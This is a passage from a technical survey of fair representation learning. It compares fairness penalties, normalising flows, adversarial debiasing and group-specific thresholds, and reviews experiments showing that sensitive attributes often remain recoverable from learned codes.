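The worst-case gap can be large even when the discrepancy is small. A user can perfectly separate the codes 0.500 and 0.501 in the earlier example, but the penalty is only about 0.000002 for c = 1. Madras and colleagues found a milder case in health records. Adding a decoder to one of their comparison models cut the discrepancy from 0.0011 to 0.000034, but a probe still identified patients' age group with 79% accuracy, compared with 74% for always guessing the larger group.

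Two methods from 2025 use distance covariance instead, one by Shi and colleagues and one by Zhou, Ip and Huang (2025), in *Fair Sufficient Representation Learning*. For two groups with population shares p and q, the squared distance covariance between Z and A works out at

2p²q² × (2 × average distance between the groups − average distance within group 0 − average distance within group 1)

This makes the same comparison with plain distances, so there is no c to choose. The general definition also covers attributes that are not groups, such as age in years. Shi and colleagues minimise

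prediction loss + λ × DC(Z, A) − μ × DC(Z, Y)

where DC is the squared distance covariance and the last term rewards codes that depend on the outcome. To target Z ⟂ A | Y, they compute DC(Z, A) separately for each outcome and take a weighted average. Their encoder receives only X, so it doesn't need A at decision time. Zhou and colleagues target only Z ⟂ A.

A low value of this penalty limits the gaps of predictors that change smoothly with the code, but several features of the formula can make the value low even when the groups' codes differ substantially. If everyone in group 0 has the code 0 and everyone in group 1 has the code 1, the penalty is 0.25 for groups of equal size but only 0.03 if one group makes up a tenth of the population. Dividing every code by 10 also divides the penalty by 10 without removing any information. Zhou and colleagues fix the scale of the codes by adding a term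 that pulls them towards a standard normal distribution. In the outcome-conditional version, the weight of each outcome is roughly proportional to the fourth power of its frequency. If 10% of applicants default, defaulters get about 0.015% of the total weight, so differences between groups among defaulters barely affect the penalty. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is weak for rare outcomes.

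Ordinary covariance is a simpler penalty but detects fewer kinds of dependence. De-Diego, Perez Suay and colleagues (2025), in *PLS-Based Approach for Fair Representation Learning*, build codes from weighted sums of features, chosen to have high covariance with Y and low covariance with A. They state that zero covariance is equivalent to demographic parity for every linear classifier, which is true of average scores but not of decisions made with a threshold. Suppose half of group 0 has the code −1 and half has 1, while everyone in group 1 has 0. The covariance is zero, yet a user who approves codes above 0.5 approves half of group 0 and nobody in group 1. If the groups are equally large, the squared distance covariance is 0.125, so that penalty would detect the difference.

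### Normalising flows

A normalising flow is a network that can run backwards, because each code corresponds to exactly one input. *Fair Normalizing Flows* (2021) trains a separate flow for each of two groups and makes their distributions of codes more similar.

With a single feature, a flow can be simple. Suppose incomes are normally distributed in each group, with a mean of $50,000 and a standard deviation of $10,000 in group 0, and a mean of $40,000 and a standard deviation of $8,000 in group 1. Each group's encoder subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. The codes then have a standard normal distribution in both groups, so Z ⟂ A. A code of 1 corresponds to an income of $60,000 in group 0 and $48,000 in group 1. The producer must know A at decision time to choose the encoder, but matching the distributions does not require Y.

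Because the flows can run backwards, the producer can calculate how common each code is in each group from how common the corresponding features are. The producer can then write down the optimal adversary instead of training one. If the producer's model of the features is correct, a distance near zero rules out a large gap for every user. If the model assumes that incomes in group 1 are normally distributed and they are not, the groups' codes will differ in ways that the calculation misses.

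*Fair Group-Shared Representations with Normalizing Flows* (2022) trains one flow on a chosen "pivot" group and another on everyone, with the same target distribution for both. The shared flow does not need A at decision time, but because it is a reversible function of X alone, its codes preserve all the information X contains about A. Even if the codes of the whole population match the target distribution, the codes of each group may not. Cerrato and colleagues prove a similar result for deterministic networks whose layers never map different inputs to the same output, which excludes networks that use rounding or added noise. Separate flows avoid the problem because they can give the same code to people in different groups with different features, such as incomes of $60,000 and $48,000.

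### A penalty on average scores

A designer who cares only about predictions can leave Z alone. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, examined a common penalty for demographic parity:

λ × (average score in group 1 − average score in group 0)²

The designer adds this penalty to the prediction loss. Computing it requires A during training but not at decision time, and doesn't require Y. A designer who wants equalised odds can compute the penalty separately for repayers and defaulters, which requires Y.

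A penalty of zero means that average scores are equal in the training data, but approval rates can still differ. If the probabilities in the prototype example were scores, the penalty would be zero, but a threshold of 0.6 would give a 50-point gap in approval rates. The bank has to measure the gap at the threshold it will use.

Each value of λ requires a new training run, and too large a value can make the scores nearly constant. In one task, Lohaus and colleagues trained a model to predict from a photograph whether a person was labelled attractive, with sex as the sensitive attribute. None of the values they tried brought the parity gap much below 10 points.

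### An adversary that sees only the prediction

*Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) also trains an adversary, but gives it only the predictor's output. For equalised odds, the adversary also receives Y, and for equal opportunity it trains only on people with the relevant outcome. The output is the score rather than the final decision, so that gradients can pass through it. An optimal adversary would therefore enforce independence of the score, and so of decisions made at any threshold.

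At each step, the adversary changes to reduce its own loss L_A, and the predictor's weights move in the direction opposite to

∇L_P − proj(∇L_P) − α × ∇L_A

Here L_P is the prediction loss, ∇ denotes a gradient (the direction in which a loss rises fastest), and proj(∇L_P) is the part of ∇L_P that lies along ∇L_A. Subtracting this part prevents updates that improve the predictor's accuracy from also helping the adversary. The last term makes the adversary's task harder.

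Suppose the predictor has two weights, with ∇L_P = (2, 1), ∇L_A = (1, 0) and α = 0.2. The projection of ∇L_P onto ∇L_A is (2, 0), so the formula gives (−0.2, 1). Per unit of step size, a small step in the opposite direction lowers the prediction loss by 0.6 and raises the adversary's loss by 0.2. Without the projection, the formula would give (1.8, 1), and the step would lower the adversary's loss by 1.8 per unit.

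The predictor may receive A, and Zhang and colleagues show in a toy example how it can use A to achieve parity. The inputs are the group A, coded 0 or 1, and a measurement u that is on average one unit higher in group 1. An ordinary model gave both inputs a weight of about 0.7. With the adversary, the weights became about 0.6 for u and −0.6 for A. The predictor was in effect using u − A, which has the same distribution in both groups, so it satisfied parity even though its inputs still included A.

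The adversary's loss should end up high. If the adversary is optimal, parity holds when its loss equals the entropy H(A), the loss from guessing with only the group sizes. For equalised odds, the corresponding value is H(A | Y). The shortfall from the relevant value should be near zero. The loss can reveal a difference between groups that accuracy misses when one group is much larger. In an example that Madras and colleagues constructed, 95% of people belong to group 0, and a one-bit output is positive for 3% of group 0 and 40% of group 1. The most accurate guess is group 0 for everybody, but the adversary's loss is 0.167 nats, below the entropy of 0.199.

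A shortfall of zero gives no information about Z, and it may result from a weak adversary. Zhang and colleagues prove that training reaches the desired condition if it converges, but they concede that neural networks mostly don't meet the proof's assumptions. They describe adversarial training as "hard to get right and often touchy". When they aimed for equalised odds, early models often ended up closer to parity, and they had to increase α gradually during training.

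### Thresholds chosen after training

In 2016, Hardt and colleagues proposed leaving the trained model unchanged and adjusting how the bank uses the model's score. For each group, the bank plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, which gives the ROC curve. For equal opportunity, it picks one threshold per group so that the true positive rates match.

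Equalised odds requires both groups to be at the same point on the plot, and the two curves may meet only where the bank approves everybody or nobody. Hardt and colleagues solve this with randomness. In a group whose curve is higher, the bank can use two thresholds, refusing everyone below the lower one, approving everyone above the higher one and approving those in between at random with a fixed probability. This lets it reach points below the curve, including points attainable in the other group.

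The same idea works for a model that outputs only yes or no. The earlier lender approved 90% of repayers and 10% of defaulters in group 0, but 70% and 30% in group 1. It can equalise the rates by reversing a random quarter of its decisions in group 0, which means randomly rejecting some repayers it would otherwise have approved. It then approves 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10% = 70% of repayers in that group and, by the same calculation, 30% of defaulters.

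The bank needs A for every applicant, but it needs Y only for the past cases it uses to choose the thresholds. Hardt and colleagues prove that if the score is the best possible estimate from X and A, the bank can use the score and A after training to derive a predictor with the lowest expected loss of any that satisfies equalised odds. If the score is imperfect, the extra loss is at most 2√2 times the largest difference between its distribution and that of the ideal score within any group and outcome. If that difference is 0.01 and each error has a loss of at most 1, the extra expected loss per person is at most 0.03.

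This method does not use a training loss. The bank can make the odds gap zero on its past cases by construction, so it has to check the gap on new ones. Z does not change, so the method does not protect against anyone else who uses the codes.

### Comparison of the methods

In the table, "near zero" refers to the fairness loss, the shortfall from the entropy for the output adversary, and the measured gap for thresholds. Many of the methods also use Y to keep the model accurate, but the fourth column omits this use.

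| Method | Criterion targeted | A needed at decision time? | Y needed for the fairness part? | What a value near zero shows | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | Z ⟂ A | Only with group-specific feature weights | No | Groups have similar average assignments to each prototype | That the assignment probabilities are independent of A |
| LAFTR | Z ⟂ A, or Z ⟂ A ∣ Y | Only if the encoder uses it | Only for Z ⟂ A ∣ Y | The current adversary fails | That a new adversary would fail |
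| Maximum mean discrepancy | Z ⟂ A | Yes, in the variational fair autoencoder | No | Codes are about as similar between groups as within them | That the worst-case gap is small |
| Distance covariance | Z ⟂ A, or Z ⟂ A ∣ Y | No | Only for Z ⟂ A ∣ Y | Smooth predictors have small gaps | That sharp thresholds, small groups or rare outcomes are safe |
| One flow per group | Z ⟂ A | Yes | No | The worst-case gap is small if the model of the features is right | That the model of the features is right |
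| Penalty on average scores | Demographic parity | No | No | Average scores are nearly equal | That approval rates are nearly equal |
| Output adversary | Demographic parity or equalised odds | Only if the predictor uses it | Only for equalised odds | The adversary learns little about A from the score | That Z is independent of A, or that a stronger adversary would fail |
| Group-specific thresholds | Equalised odds or equal opportunity | Yes | Yes, to choose the thresholds | Error rates match in past cases | That they match in new cases, or that Z is independent of A |

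## Experiments that remove the attribute from the representation

The guarantees for an independent representation are useful only if training can produce one. To check a trained encoder, researchers train a probe to see how well it can still predict the sensitive attribute A from the code Z, and they measure the parity gap or odds gap of predictors that use Z.

In experiments from 2026, Parikh and colleagues trained 1,800 models on tables of personal data and 60 on chest X-rays. None of their encoders made the representation Z exactly independent of the sensitive attribute A. When an encoder came close, the parity gap nearly disappeared, but the odds gap grew on four of seven tasks. Earlier experiments help explain both results.

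### Why one-to-one networks keep the attribute

Cerrato and colleagues gave a theoretical reason to expect removal to fail. They adapted it from *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020), which examines how much the layers of a network retain about its input. Suppose that every layer of an encoder is deterministic and one-to-one, so that two different inputs never get the same output. The theorem says that the code then carries exactly as much information about the attribute as the original features do:

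I(Z; A) = I(X; A)

The proof uses entropy, written H, which measures how uncertain a quantity is. For discrete features,

I(Z; A) = H(Z) + H(A) − H(Z, A)

A one-to-one encoder gives each distinct set of features X its own code Z. This relabelling doesn't change the entropy of the features, either alone or jointly with A, so H(Z) = H(X) and H(Z, A) = H(X, A). Z therefore has the same mutual information with A as X does. Someone with a full list of which code belongs to which features could look up the features and guess the group from them.

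Cerrato and colleagues state the theorem for networks with a one-to-one activation function, such as tanh or the sigmoid, which a layer applies to each of its numbers. This condition is too weak, because a layer's weights can also map different inputs to the same value. In the toy example by Zhang and colleagues, the predictor learned to use u − A, which equals 2 both for someone in group 0 with a measurement u of 2 and for someone in group 1 with a measurement of 3. Applying tanh afterwards still gives both people the same code. If the measurements in group 1 have the same distribution as those in group 0 but are one unit higher, this deterministic network makes its code independent of A.

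However, this works only if the weights are exactly right. If the measurements are whole numbers and the network computes u − 0.999 × A instead, every code in group 1 ends in .001, so a user can tell each person's group from their code.

Cerrato and colleagues list several other exceptions. The common activation function ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so it can give different people the same code. An encoder can also round its codes to a few values or add random noise. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds too, so a computer returns exactly 1 for the sigmoid of a large enough input, although the true value is always below 1. A network that keeps all the information can still make it harder to extract, so a probe may do worse on the codes than on the original features.

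A drawback of ReLU is that, if the features are discrete, the mutual information between the code and A can take only a limited number of values. It stays constant for most small changes in the weights and then jumps, so the gradient gives no direction for reducing it.

### Searching for what remains

To test whether the theorem matters in practice, Cerrato and colleagues ran eight methods on six datasets: COMPAS, Adult, German credit records, a bank's marketing data, and census data from Alaska and Hawaii. They chose Alaska and Hawaii because flexible models recovered race from the features much better than linear ones did, which suggested that race would be hard to remove.

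For each method and dataset, they split the data at random 15 times and chose the model's settings by cross-validation. They then retrained the model with eleven values of γ, the weight on the fairness loss, from 0 to 1. Finally, they used an automated machine-learning program, which tries many kinds of classifier, to try to predict the sensitive attribute from the codes. The experiment took about 225,000 ordinary model fits and 110,000 automated ones.

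The methods' predictions were about equally good, and a higher γ led to smaller parity gaps, but their codes differed much more. For four methods that add noise or round their codes, including the variational fair autoencoder, the automated search predicted the sensitive attribute little better than chance once γ was high. For the other four, whose encoders were deterministic and did not round, it stayed well above chance at many or all values of γ. One of those four, an adversarially trained network, had the best results of all on COMPAS for accuracy and parity, so testing only its decisions would not have revealed that its codes still contained information about the attribute.

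The theorem is only part of the explanation. One of the successful encoders was deterministic but rounded its codes, so success does not require noise. When Cerrato and colleagues replaced tanh with ReLU in the adversarial network, the theorem no longer applied, yet the network still failed to remove the attribute consistently. A weak adversary could explain that failure. The experimental design may also have put some methods at a disadvantage, because the researchers chose each model's settings for accuracy with the fairness loss off and kept them when they turned it on.

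The prototype method of Zemel and colleagues was also among the four that leaked. Cerrato and colleagues used a software version that returns continuous numbers, whereas the original assigns each person to one prototype at random. Such numbers can depend on the sensitive attribute even when the fairness loss is zero, as the earlier example with assignment probabilities showed.

Cerrato and colleagues suggest that a weak predictor is enough to explain why the decisions were even-handed when the codes were not. When Y and A are correlated, a model that predicts Y badly also tends to have a small parity gap. The formula for the parity gap under equalised odds, |π₀ − π₁| × |TPR − FPR|, implies the same, since |TPR − FPR| is small for a predictor that barely separates repayers from defaulters.

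Parikh and colleagues also had trouble removing sex from representations of X-rays. They measured each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen man a higher score for "male" than a randomly chosen woman. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. They first tried adversarial training at eight adversary strengths, with five runs of each. Probes could still recover sex with an AUROC of about 0.95, even from a model for detecting fluid in the lungs (edema) whose odds gap was only 0.03.

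They then compared 51 configurations of other methods on the edema task. The table gives the range for some of them, with the AUROC for diagnosing edema in the last column.

| Method | Probe for sex | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| LEACE, which removes what linear probes use | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| LEACE applied to random non-linear features | 0.83–0.91 | 0.82–0.84 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.51–0.65 | 0.80–0.82 |
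| Variational bottleneck with the same penalty | 0.50–0.54 | 0.80–0.81 |
| Obliviator | 0.50–0.51 | 0.75–0.76 |
| Same output for everyone | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the third row, linear probes performed close to chance, and only non-linear probes found the remaining information about the attribute. The variational bottleneck adds noise to its codes, which is one way around the theorem. A single noisy code revealed almost nothing about sex, but the method failed when Parikh and colleagues tested repeated codes for the same image, or the average code. A producer who relies on noise must therefore release only one noisy code per person. Parikh and colleagues trained each configuration only once, and they warn against reading the results as general limits of the methods.

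Other recent work also suggests that removal is incomplete. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026), a logistic regression trained after adversarial training still recovered considerable information about the attributes, though usually less as the adversary's weight increased. In *FairSplit*, Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026) collect sensitive information in one part of the representation and let the classifier use only the other. They prove a limit on the difference between groups' average outputs, but only for linear classifiers.

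### Tasks that the encoder was not trained for

Incomplete removal is more dangerous when a new user applies the codes to a different task. Pouget and colleagues built the TransFair benchmark to measure this risk. Each of its two datasets has one outcome for training the encoder and four others for testing it.

The census dataset covers 183,896 people in California, with sex as the sensitive attribute. The encoder learns from whether someone earns more than $50,000, and the other outcomes also concern earnings and employment. The health dataset has 218,415 records of hospital stays, with age above or below 60 as the sensitive attribute. Its encoder learns from a general index of other illnesses, and the test outcomes are specific groups of conditions.

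Pouget and colleagues chose test outcomes that resemble the training outcome to different degrees. In the census data, the closest test outcome matches the training outcome for 86% of people and the most distant for 55%. In the health data, the range is 70% to 50%. They also chose only tasks on which an ordinary model has a parity gap of 5 to 50 points, so that there was some unfairness to remove.

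The experiments used encoders trained with five published methods, including FARE and Fair Normalizing Flows, at many settings. A small neural network then learned to predict each outcome from the codes without regard to fairness. All five methods did reasonably well on outcomes close to the training outcome but much worse on distant ones. In the health data, some of the supposedly fair codes led to larger parity gaps than an ordinary model trained on the original records.

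A model trained on an encoder's output can have a larger gap between its predictions for older and younger patients than a model trained on the full records, even though an encoder that sees only the records cannot add information about age. The encoder cannot increase the largest gap that a user could produce, but it can increase the gap that an ordinary user does produce. Suppose that 60% of older and 40% of younger patients have arthritis, that the two groups are equally large, and that the full records show who has it. A model trained on the records predicts perfectly, with a gap of 20 points. Now suppose an encoder built for another task drops the arthritis entry but keeps a flag that marks 80% of older and 20% of younger patients and is unrelated to arthritis within each age group. Among flagged patients 56% have arthritis, and among the rest 44%. Without the arthritis entry, the most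 accurate rule relies on the flag's link with age and predicts arthritis for every flagged patient, which produces a gap of 60 points.

One of Pouget and colleagues' results fits this explanation, though they don't test it directly. When they trained FARE to produce codes that preserve the original features instead of codes that predict one outcome, its results improved considerably on distant outcomes and became worse on close ones. The same change helped two other methods only slightly. The drawback for the producer is that this version of FARE was allowed up to 12,800 codes, and FARE generally can't compute its certificate above 200.

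When Pouget and colleagues trained FARE directly on each of the distant outcomes, it achieved a reasonable balance between accuracy and parity every time, so those outcomes were not simply too hard. They tested only parity, so their results don't show how the same codes would affect the odds gap. They also used only one type of small downstream network.

### Leakage and equal opportunity in text

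In *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, Shen, Han and colleagues (2022; a different team from Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli) studied the odds gap, or half of it, on text. They compared eight models on two tasks. The first was to tell happy tweets from sad ones, with the author's use of African American or Standard American English as the sensitive attribute. The second was to identify which of 28 professions a person has from a short online biography, with gender as the sensitive attribute.

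They trained a neural network to recover the attribute from each model's codes and called its accuracy "leakage". To measure fairness, they calculated the gap between the groups' true positive rates for each outcome, then took the root mean square of these gaps. The table shows both measures, averaged over five runs, with the root mean square gap in percentage points.

| Model | What it changes | Tweets: leakage | Tweets: gap | Biographies: leakage | Biographies: gap |
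|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nothing | 87.9% | 38.8 | 98.0% | 14.9 |
| INLP | Z, by removing what linear probes use | 86.7% | 14.4 | 97.6% | 11.4 |
| Adversarial | Z, with three adversaries | 78.8% | 9.6 | 88.6% | 9.4 |
| Contrastive, overall | Z, by mixing the groups | 54.2% | 11.9 | 76.3% | 15.7 |
| Contrastive, within outcomes | Z, by mixing groups with the same outcome | 80.1% | 15.9 | 84.9% | 14.8 |
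| FairBatch | Predictions, by resampling | 88.4% | 9.4 | 98.0% | 10.5 |
| EOGLB | Predictions, by reweighting errors | 85.7% | 9.9 | 97.2% | 11.6 |
| Gate | Predictions, using the attribute openly | 100.0% | 9.9 | 100.0% | 9.6 |

Gate reveals the attribute completely and still has one of the smallest gaps on both tasks. The overall contrastive method, which Shen and colleagues introduced, has the lowest leakage on both tasks, but its gap on the biographies is the largest in the table, slightly above the ordinary model's.

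Shen and colleagues found correlations of 0.07 for tweets and −0.22 for biographies between low leakage and small gaps, and concluded that there is little or no linear relationship. They calculated these by fitting a normal distribution to each method's five runs and drawing 20,000 simulated results for each of five groups of methods. The simulated results add no evidence beyond the original eight models, which are too few to rule out a moderate relationship in either direction.

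A bigger problem is that the two measurements correspond to different criteria. Leakage measures departures from Z ⟂ A, which guarantees parity, whereas equal true positive rates follow from Z ⟂ A | Y. The lender in the earlier example had a 60-point odds gap even though it satisfied Z ⟂ A exactly and base rates were equal. Shen and colleagues would have needed to measure leakage among people with the same outcome to test the relationship the theory predicts.

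Overall leakage also includes information about gender that the outcome reveals. In the biographies, 91% of nurses are women and 85% of surgeons are men. Guessing each person's gender from their true profession would be right for 63% of the training data, compared with 54% for always guessing "man". A code that contained only the profession would therefore show leakage of about 63% while satisfying Z ⟂ A | Y. The lowest leakage in the table, 76.3%, is well above that.

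This objection does not apply to the Gate result. Gate's codes reveal the attribute for everyone, so they also reveal it among people with the same outcome, yet its predictions are still among the most even. Removal is therefore not necessary for small gaps. The contrastive method's poor result is only weak evidence on whether removal is sufficient, because Shen and colleagues found that the method performs poorly when there are many outcomes. It did well in a version of the task with two professions but had the worst balance of accuracy and fairness with eight.

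### Matching each criterion with its own measurement

Parikh and colleagues measured leakage and prediction gaps both overall and within outcomes. For tabular data, they trained encoders with one normalising flow per group, because this removed the attribute more reliably than the alternatives. One version aligned the groups' codes overall, and another aligned them within each outcome. They ran 30 models for each combination of five datasets, four versions of each dataset's base rates and three random seeds, for a total of 1,800 runs.

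For their main results, they removed half the positive examples from the group with the lower base rate. In the Dutch census, where the task is to predict who has a high-level occupation, this left base rates of 20% for women and 62% for men. Overall alignment reduced the parity gap from 0.30 to 0.01, but the odds gap rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and the AUROC for predicting occupation fell from 0.90 to 0.71. With alignment within outcomes, the AUROC was 0.89 and the odds gap was 0.03, but the parity gap was still 0.27.

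The probe results explain the larger odds gap. After overall alignment, a probe tested on everyone could barely recover sex from the Dutch codes, with an AUROC of 0.52, compared with 0.77 for an ordinary model. But among people with the same outcome, its AUROC was 0.79, slightly above the ordinary model's 0.77. The effect did not depend on removing examples, since overall alignment still gave an odds gap of 0.27 on the original Dutch data.

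The next table covers all seven tasks. Each cell gives the figures for an ordinary model, overall alignment, and alignment within outcomes, in that order.

| Task | AUROC | Parity gap | Odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.89, 0.79, 0.86 | 0.40, 0.04, 0.17 | 0.28, 0.40, 0.08 |
| Dutch census | 0.90, 0.71, 0.89 | 0.30, 0.01, 0.27 | 0.05, 0.31, 0.03 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.85, 0.67, 0.85 | 0.43, 0.05, 0.40 | 0.20, 0.28, 0.28 |
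| Taiwan credit | 0.75, 0.68, 0.75 | 0.07, 0.01, 0.04 | 0.08, 0.14, 0.01 |
| COMPAS | 0.71, 0.64, 0.69 | 0.21, 0.02, 0.10 | 0.15, 0.11, 0.04 |
| X-ray: edema | 0.84, 0.83, 0.83 | 0.15, 0.01, 0.05 | 0.10, 0.05, 0.02 |
| X-ray: enlarged heart | 0.85, 0.84, 0.84 | 0.13, 0.01, 0.04 | 0.09, 0.05, 0.01 |

Overall alignment reduced the odds gap on COMPAS and on both X-ray tasks. This is consistent with the proofs, which show only that when base rates differ and the predictions are informative, parity and equalised odds cannot both hold exactly. An ordinary model can violate both, and a change that reduces one gap may then also reduce the other.

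The last figure in each parity cell helps to predict when that will happen. Where alignment within outcomes brings the odds gap close to zero, the remaining parity gap is roughly what the difference in base rates produces alone. For edema this remaining gap is 0.05, while the ordinary model's parity gap is 0.15. Two thirds of the ordinary gap was therefore excess, and removing it moved the model closer to both criteria. In the Dutch data the figures are 0.27 and 0.30, so there was almost no excess to remove. Adult is an exception, because its ordinary parity gap was more than twice what base rates would produce, yet overall alignment still increased the odds gap.

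If this explanation is right, partial removal should sometimes give a smaller odds gap than strong removal, and it did in the X-ray runs. With overall alignment at half strength, the odds gaps were 0.019 for edema and 0.010 for an enlarged heart, compared with about 0.05 for both at nearly full strength. At half strength, overall alignment also had smaller odds gaps than alignment within outcomes. Parikh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may have found benefits because their methods failed to remove all information about the group.

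Alignment within outcomes did not reduce the odds gap on Communities and Crime, where the task is to predict which American communities have high rates of violent crime. The test set has only 400 rows, and one combination of group and outcome has fewer than 80. The odds gap was 0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.16 across training runs, so it is unclear whether the method widened the gap or the test set was too small to show its effect.

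The reported results are also inconsistent for alignment within outcomes, where the figures for each random seed in an appendix do not match the averages in the table above. On Adult, the odds gaps for the three seeds are 0.41, 0.41 and 0.48, but the reported average is 0.08. The figures for overall alignment do match. The appendix may list a different configuration, but until someone resolves the discrepancy, the evidence that alignment within outcomes reduces the odds gap on tabular data is weaker than it appears from the averages.

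The gaps also depend on the threshold. Parikh and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised TPR − FPR on separate data. For overall alignment on Adult, it was 0.17. At a threshold of 0.5, the same model's odds gap falls from 0.40 to 0.06 because it then predicts a high income for very few people, and a model that gave everyone the same prediction would have no gap.

None of these encoders satisfied its criterion exactly. After overall alignment, the best probes reached an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.58 on the tabular data and 0.62 to 0.64 on the X-rays. Parikh and colleagues also set a stricter test for the X-ray codes, which required statistical confidence that a probe's AUROC was at most 0.55. None of the 18 encoders aligned within outcomes passed, and the researchers came to regard the test as unrealistic for medical images. They acknowledge that they created the differences in base rates artificially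 and that real differences may not resemble them.

In a smaller experiment, Parikh and colleagues started from the ordinary Dutch model and aligned only the distribution of its score R between the groups. This reduced the parity gap to 0.01, the same as aligning the codes, but gave an AUROC of 0.81 rather than 0.71. In theory, requiring independence of the code or of the score reduces accuracy equally when there is one known task and the encoder is unrestricted. In this experiment, aligning the whole code reduced accuracy about twice as much as aligning only the score that the decisions depend on.

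## Experiments on models whose predictions are already equal

Experiments on image classifiers found that penalizing unequal predictions across groups increased the information about the group in the representation. The penalty applies only to predictions, but one might expect it to remove some of this information as a side effect, since equal predictions seem to require little of it.

### Face classifiers trained for parity

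Lohaus and colleagues used CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels each. From nine of these labels, such as "smiling", "young" and "male", they formed all 72 ordered pairs of an outcome and a sensitive attribute. For each pair, they trained ResNet50, a standard image network, at twelve strengths of the penalty on average scores. Z is the set of 2,048 numbers that the network's last layer before the output produces for each photograph. After training, they froze the network and fitted a logistic regression to recover the sensitive attribute from Z.

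In 71 of the 72 pairs, the attribute became easier to recover as the penalty grew stronger, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. The other pair showed a negative trend that could easily be chance. With "attractive" as the outcome and sex as the attribute, the probe's accuracy rose by more than 8 percentage points, to 98%. A network trained directly to recognise sex was no more accurate.

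The same trend appeared with a much smaller network, with a second set of photographs, and with massaging, a method that changes the training labels. It relabels the most promising negative examples in the disadvantaged group as positive and the least promising positive examples in the advantaged group as negative. The trend was significant for fewer pairs when the penalty used the absolute difference between average scores instead of its square.

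These networks made more even predictions than an ordinary network, but a 10-point gap remained for "attractive", so their predictions were not always equal. A linear probe also measures only information that is easy to extract, so the ordinary network may have contained as much information about sex in a less accessible form.

### Why parity rewards knowing the group

Suppose a person's outcome is positive with probability η, given all the predictor's inputs. Approving rather than refusing this person changes the expected number of correct decisions by η − (1 − η), or 2η − 1. A bank that maximizes only accuracy therefore approves everyone with η above 0.5.

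To reach parity, the bank has to refuse some people it would have approved in one group, approve some it would have refused in the other, or both. Accuracy falls least when the bank changes its decisions for people with η close to 0.5. Refusing someone with η = 0.55 reduces the expected number of correct decisions by 0.1, while refusing someone with η = 0.90 reduces it by 0.8. The most accurate rule that satisfies parity therefore uses a higher threshold in one group and a lower one in the other, a result that Lohaus and colleagues credit to Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2018). For groups of equal size, the thresholds are 0.5 + m and 0.5 − m, where m is just large enough to equalise the approval rates.

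A network that doesn't receive A can still apply this rule if it can estimate A. Write q₀ and q₁ for the probabilities, given the features, that the person belongs to group 0 and to group 1. The best rule is then to approve if

η > 0.5 + m × (q₀ − q₁)

If the group is certain from a photograph, q₀ − q₁ is 1 or −1, and the rule is the same as having a separate threshold for each group. So a network trained for both accuracy and parity does better if it infers each person's sex, just as the toy predictor of Zhang and colleagues used A to satisfy parity.

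The last layer does not have to contain the estimate of the sensitive attribute. A network could make the adjustment in an earlier layer and pass on only the resulting decision, which is a representation independent of the attribute if parity holds. But the penalty applies only to the output, so training does not favor that arrangement. Lohaus and colleagues expected that methods for learning fair representations would not show the effect in the last layer, and left open whether earlier layers of such networks show it.

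### Two heads merged into one

To test this explanation, Lohaus and colleagues built a network that infers the attribute openly. Its last layer z(x) feeds two output units, called heads:

f(x) = w_f · z(x) + b_f

g(x) = w_g · z(x) + b_g

Training makes f predict the outcome and pushes g towards 1 for one group and 0 for the other. The designer then combines them into a single score, F(x) = f(x) + a₁ × g(x) + a₂, and approves everyone for whom F is positive.

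Suppose g is 1 for men and 0 for women, a₁ = 2 and a₂ = −1. A woman then needs f above 1 and a man needs f above −1. Since f is a logistic score, these cutoffs correspond to predicted chances of 73% and 27%. Substituting the formulas for the heads gives

F(x) = (w_f + a₁ × w_g) · z(x) + (b_f + a₁ × b_g + a₂)

The first bracket is a single list of weights and the second is a single number. The merged network therefore has the same architecture as an ordinary network with one head, so nobody could tell from its architecture that it applies different thresholds to men and women.

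The designer can also search for a₁ and a₂ without retraining. With sex as the attribute, the merged network cut the parity gap by 80% for all eight outcomes, while the penalty did so for only one.

The researchers then asked whether the penalised networks behave like the merged one. They chose a₁ and a₂ so that F copied the decisions of a penalised network as closely as possible. For "attractive", F agreed with that network about as often as a second penalised network trained from a different random start did. Conversely, subtracting a multiple of g from the penalised network's score roughly restored the decisions of an ordinary network.

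With this copy, they could change a person's inferred sex without changing anything else in the formula. They replaced each person's value of g with the median value for the other sex. For the most even networks, this changed up to 30% of decisions, compared with about 7% when they retrained a network. With massaging, up to 35% of decisions changed. For "smiling", where the penalty had reduced the gap only from 15 points to 10, few decisions changed, and the effect was hard to distinguish from the variation from retraining.

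The 30% figure applies to the copy, and two networks can reach the same decisions in different ways. The match in behaviour is still good evidence that the penalised networks treat men and women with similar scores differently, which Lohaus and colleagues argue may be unlawful in the United States. They claim this only for some methods and datasets. The effect is also more likely to appear with photographs of faces, because sex is easy to infer from them.

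### Equal rates and matched pairs

In a matched-pair test, a researcher writes two applications that are identical except for a signal of sex or other group membership, usually a name, and checks whether both get the same decision. Demographic parity instead compares approval rates between the groups as they are, including any differences in income or credit history.

Suppose a lender ignores names and approves everyone with a credit score above 700, so it treats every matched pair equally. If 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 score above 700, its parity gap is 20 points. Group-specific thresholds can bring the parity gap to zero, but everyone whose score lies between the two thresholds would get a different decision in the other group.

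Research on language models mostly uses matched pairs. Both groups in these datasets have the same qualifications by construction, so treating the pairs equally also produces equal approval rates. This doesn't show that the rates would be equal among a real lender's applicants. The datasets also usually lack true outcomes, so researchers can't compute an odds gap.

The two criteria also create different incentives during training. Parity can reward a network for inferring the group, but matched-pair tests do not, because a rule that never uses the name passes all of them. If a language model passes and still encodes what the name suggests, the encoding must have another cause. The model may need the information for other work, such as choosing a pronoun.

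### Mortgage applications with different names

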